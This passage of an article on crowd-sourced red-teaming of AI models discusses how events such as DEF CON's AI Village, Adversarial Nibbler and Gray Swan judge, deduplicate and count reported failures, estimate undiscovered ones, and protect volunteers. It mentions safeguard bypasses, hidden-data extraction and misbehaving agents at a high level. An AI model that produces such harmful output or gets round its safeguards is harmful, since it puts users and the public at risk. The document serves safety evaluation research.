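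The raters rarely agreed with participants about stereotypes. Participants said that 407 of their images showed stereotypes or bias, but a majority of raters chose that label for only three. Participants labelled 821 images sexually explicit, and a majority of raters chose that label for 769. The raters were 92% accurate on gold images, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the disagreement about stereotypes. Quaye and colleagues think that people's backgrounds affect what they recognise as a stereotype, and that the raters were probably less diverse than the participants. A majority rule can therefore discard the local knowledge that a public exercise is meant to collect. A project could instead send an image to someone who knows the culture concerned whenever at least one rater sees a stereotype, which happened for 150 images.

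AI Village had the same difficulty at a trial event before DEF CON 2023. Its *Generative Red Team Recap* reports that one organiser could not grade several submissions for lack of the right cultural background. IMDA gave its annotators training and a written guide, and recommends consulting people in each country about what counts as harmful.

Judging takes a lot of work. Adversarial Nibbler's raters spent just over five minutes on each example, so five ratings for each of 1,518 submissions took more than 630 hours. The 2025 Gray Swan contest had 1.8 million attempts, too many to judge that way. It used AI for the first verdict and let participants appeal to human experts. Appeals can correct wrongly rejected attempts, but participants have little reason to appeal when an attempt is wrongly accepted. The researchers later used a stricter AI judge when selecting attacks for a benchmark.

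A valid failure may also be a fluke, so developers need to know how often it happens. IMDA (2025) notes that models could give a harmless answer and then a harmful one to the same prompt. If a prompt produces a bad answer 5% of the time, someone who tries it 14 times has a 51% chance of seeing at least one.

The organisers of DEF CON's 2024 event tried to make participants demonstrate systematic flaws in OLMo, an open language model. The 495 participants wrote 200 reports (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*). A panel that included staff from OLMo's developer and outside safety researchers checked whether each report met this standard, and sent most of them back at the first stage. The most common fault was giving only a single example of a known problem.

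The panel introduced $50 awards for interesting single examples, alongside $500 awards for systematic flaws. Participants produced so many single examples of bypassed safeguards that the panel stopped paying for them after the first day. One participant later collected broader evidence and earned $2,350 of the $7,400 awarded at the event. The system logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide failed attempts.

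### Counting the same failure twice

The 1,518 submissions to Adversarial Nibbler contained only 1,240 unique prompts, so 18% reused a prompt. Many of these were different images from the same prompt, which can be useful evidence that the prompt repeatedly causes failures, but they add little variety.

The DEF CON 2023 slides don't separate repeated findings from new ones. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies aimed at the same model and task, which left 8,648 successes, but this filter missed copies with small changes in wording. One participant supplied 63 nearly identical successes across 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios. These successes show that a weakness is widespread, but a developer looking for different weaknesses should count them as one.

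Organisers can reward variety directly. OpenAI's 2025 challenge offered $500,000 for previously unidentified vulnerabilities, according to Weedon's *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (2025). It attracted over 5,900 participants, but MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) puts the number ranked at just over 600. Even if some people competed in teams, many participants probably never submitted anything.

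### Would paid red-teamers do better?

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Anthropic, 2022) describes an early project in which paid crowd workers tested three sizes and four types of model. As with preference labels, paying people lets an organiser decide who tests what, but it doesn't guarantee variety, because a small group of red-teamers could keep using the methods they know.

No experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to paid or unpaid red-teaming, but the Singapore exercise compared experts with a wider public who took part online. Annotators accepted almost the same share of both groups' submissions. The experts averaged 25 accepted submissions each in half a day, while the online participants averaged six each over nearly two weeks. The online participants could take part whenever they liked, so the gap may reflect time spent as well as skill. Similar acceptance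 rates also don't show that the groups found equally important or varied faults.

### Why these figures don't measure safety

A developer can use red-teaming data as a list of faults to fix. It then matters little if half the submissions are invalid, provided that somebody can identify the valid ones and they cover many different faults. One of the 200 reports at DEF CON 2024 showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The developer changed the documentation, which could be read as supporting that use.

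Estimating how often a model fails is a different task, and here the same data can mislead. Wildlife sightings such as eBird's have the same problem, because they record where observers went as well as where animals live. At DEF CON 2023, participants held 12 times as many conversations about extracting a hidden credit card number as about overcorrection, meaning inconsistent treatment of majority and minority groups. ITPro Today gives acceptance rates for some of the topics:

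| Challenge | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden credit card number | 2,350 | More than 50% |
| Wrong arithmetic | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invented places | 1,069 | 61% |
| Claims that some groups are less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excuses for human rights violations | 529 | 20% |
| False legal information | 435 | 45% |
| Overcorrection | 191 | 40% |

The 76% for arithmetic is the share of submissions that judges accepted. Participants had looked for mistakes and chosen which conversations to submit, so the figure isn't the chatbots' error rate in arithmetic.

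An overall rate also depends on which challenges people prefer. At these rates, judges would accept 65% of submissions if 80% were about arithmetic and 20% about human rights, but only 31% if the proportions were reversed, even with the same models. The event's published data don't identify each model's developer, and some of the eight models had far more safeguards than others, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The results therefore can't give a failure rate for any one company's chatbot.

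Good design can make comparisons between models fairer. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and gave each participant a random default model. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers each, and success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, which probably reflects real differences between the models. But the researchers warn against reading these rates as real-world frequencies, because participants could see more of an agent's work than most real attackers could, and skilled people made a large share of the attempts.

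Re-running old attacks on a new model can also mislead, because a collection of successful attacks includes some that succeeded by luck. Suppose 100 attacks each worked once, but only 60 work on a second try against the same model. A developer who tested them only on an updated version could also see 60 work and wrongly credit the update with fixing 40 faults. The developer should re-run the attacks on both versions. To find out how often ordinary users encounter failures, the developer also needs a random sample of ordinary conversations.

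### Estimating the failures nobody has found

Even a long list of faults leaves a developer wondering how many are missing. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the species in a forest. The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, uses the species that they have seen only once or twice. For red-teaming, it is

estimated kinds of failure = S + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

where S is the number of kinds found so far, f₁ is the number found exactly once and f₂ is the number found exactly twice.

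Suppose volunteers submit 500 valid reports, which judges sort into 60 kinds of failure. Volunteers reported 24 of these kinds once and 12 twice. The estimated total is 60 + 24² / (2 × 12) = 84 kinds, so about 24 are still missing. If volunteers had reported nearly every kind many times, the list would probably be close to complete.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose there are N kinds of failure and each turns up at random, λ (lambda) times on average. The expected numbers of kinds found zero, one and two times are then

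N × e^(−λ), N × λ × e^(−λ) and N × λ² × e^(−λ) / 2

Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives N × e^(−λ), the number of kinds that nobody has found. In practice, some failures are much easier to find than others, so the formula tends to give too low a number and its result is best treated as a minimum.

The estimate assumes that reports are independent, that the model stays the same, and that judges sort failures into kinds consistently. If they split one kind into several, they create extra kinds that appear only once and raise the estimate. Contest rules and copying can also change it a great deal:

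| Situation | Found once | Found twice | Estimated still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reports | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| Participants copy six of the kinds found once | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Only first reports earn a prize, so eight second reports never arrive | 32 | 4 | 128 |

The number of kinds found is 60 in every row. An organiser can reduce the problem by counting the people who found each kind instead of the reports they sent, and by accepting repeat findings even if only the first wins a prize.

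The estimate also leaves out failures that the participants had no realistic chance of finding. Visitors to Adversarial Nibbler's website were mostly from North America and Asia, and hardly any were from Africa. The same participants might never have found images that only someone from a particular African country would recognise as offensive, however long they kept working.

### What volunteers should not have to do

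Red-teamers may see disturbing material, sometimes without expecting it. AI Village first planned its 2023 event around image-generating models but switched to text because images have a greater psychological effect. It also avoided common triggers and had a therapist on call, but none of the roughly 2,200 participants asked for help. This is encouraging for short, supervised sessions, but it is weaker evidence about people who work alone for weeks, such as the Adversarial Nibbler participant who tried about 7,161 prompts.

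Quaye and colleagues gave participants support materials and encouraged them to decide which kinds of harm they were willing to investigate. The researchers hired professional raters because they thought it unethical to require participants to check other people's images. Using volunteers to find harmful material therefore doesn't remove the cost of paying people to review it.

Volunteers also need legal protection, since a company may suspend the account of someone who keeps asking for prohibited material. AI Village arranged access that allowed such requests. McGregor and colleagues call for a "safe harbor" that would legally protect independent testers even if a developer has no formal programme for reporting faults.

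The risks are greater with agents, which could cause damage outside the test. According to Kahn, Gray Swan uses simulated environments and monitors what agents do. It also requires a person to direct each agent and bans participants who ignore a misbehaving agent.

Some subjects are unsuitable for red-teaming by an open crowd. Volunteers and judges need training in chemistry, for example, to tell whether a model's dangerous chemical instructions would work, and a volunteer with that training may end up holding usable instructions. McGregor and colleagues advise developers to prohibit any use of a model if they can't assess fault reports about that use.

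Testing before release is also a problem, because developers may want to keep both the model and its faults secret. The 2025 Gray Swan contest included several unreleased models under anonymous names, but Kahn reports that everything on the public site now has safeguards. For private tests, which sometimes use models without safeguards, the company selects people and has them sign nondisclosure agreements.

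Publishing what volunteers find can help attackers as well as researchers. The 2023 DEF CON organisers agreed to wait six months before disclosing the findings. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had succeeded against an open model but failed against every closed commercial model they tested. They gave the complete data only to the British and American governments' AI institutes, and gave each developer the attacks on its own models.
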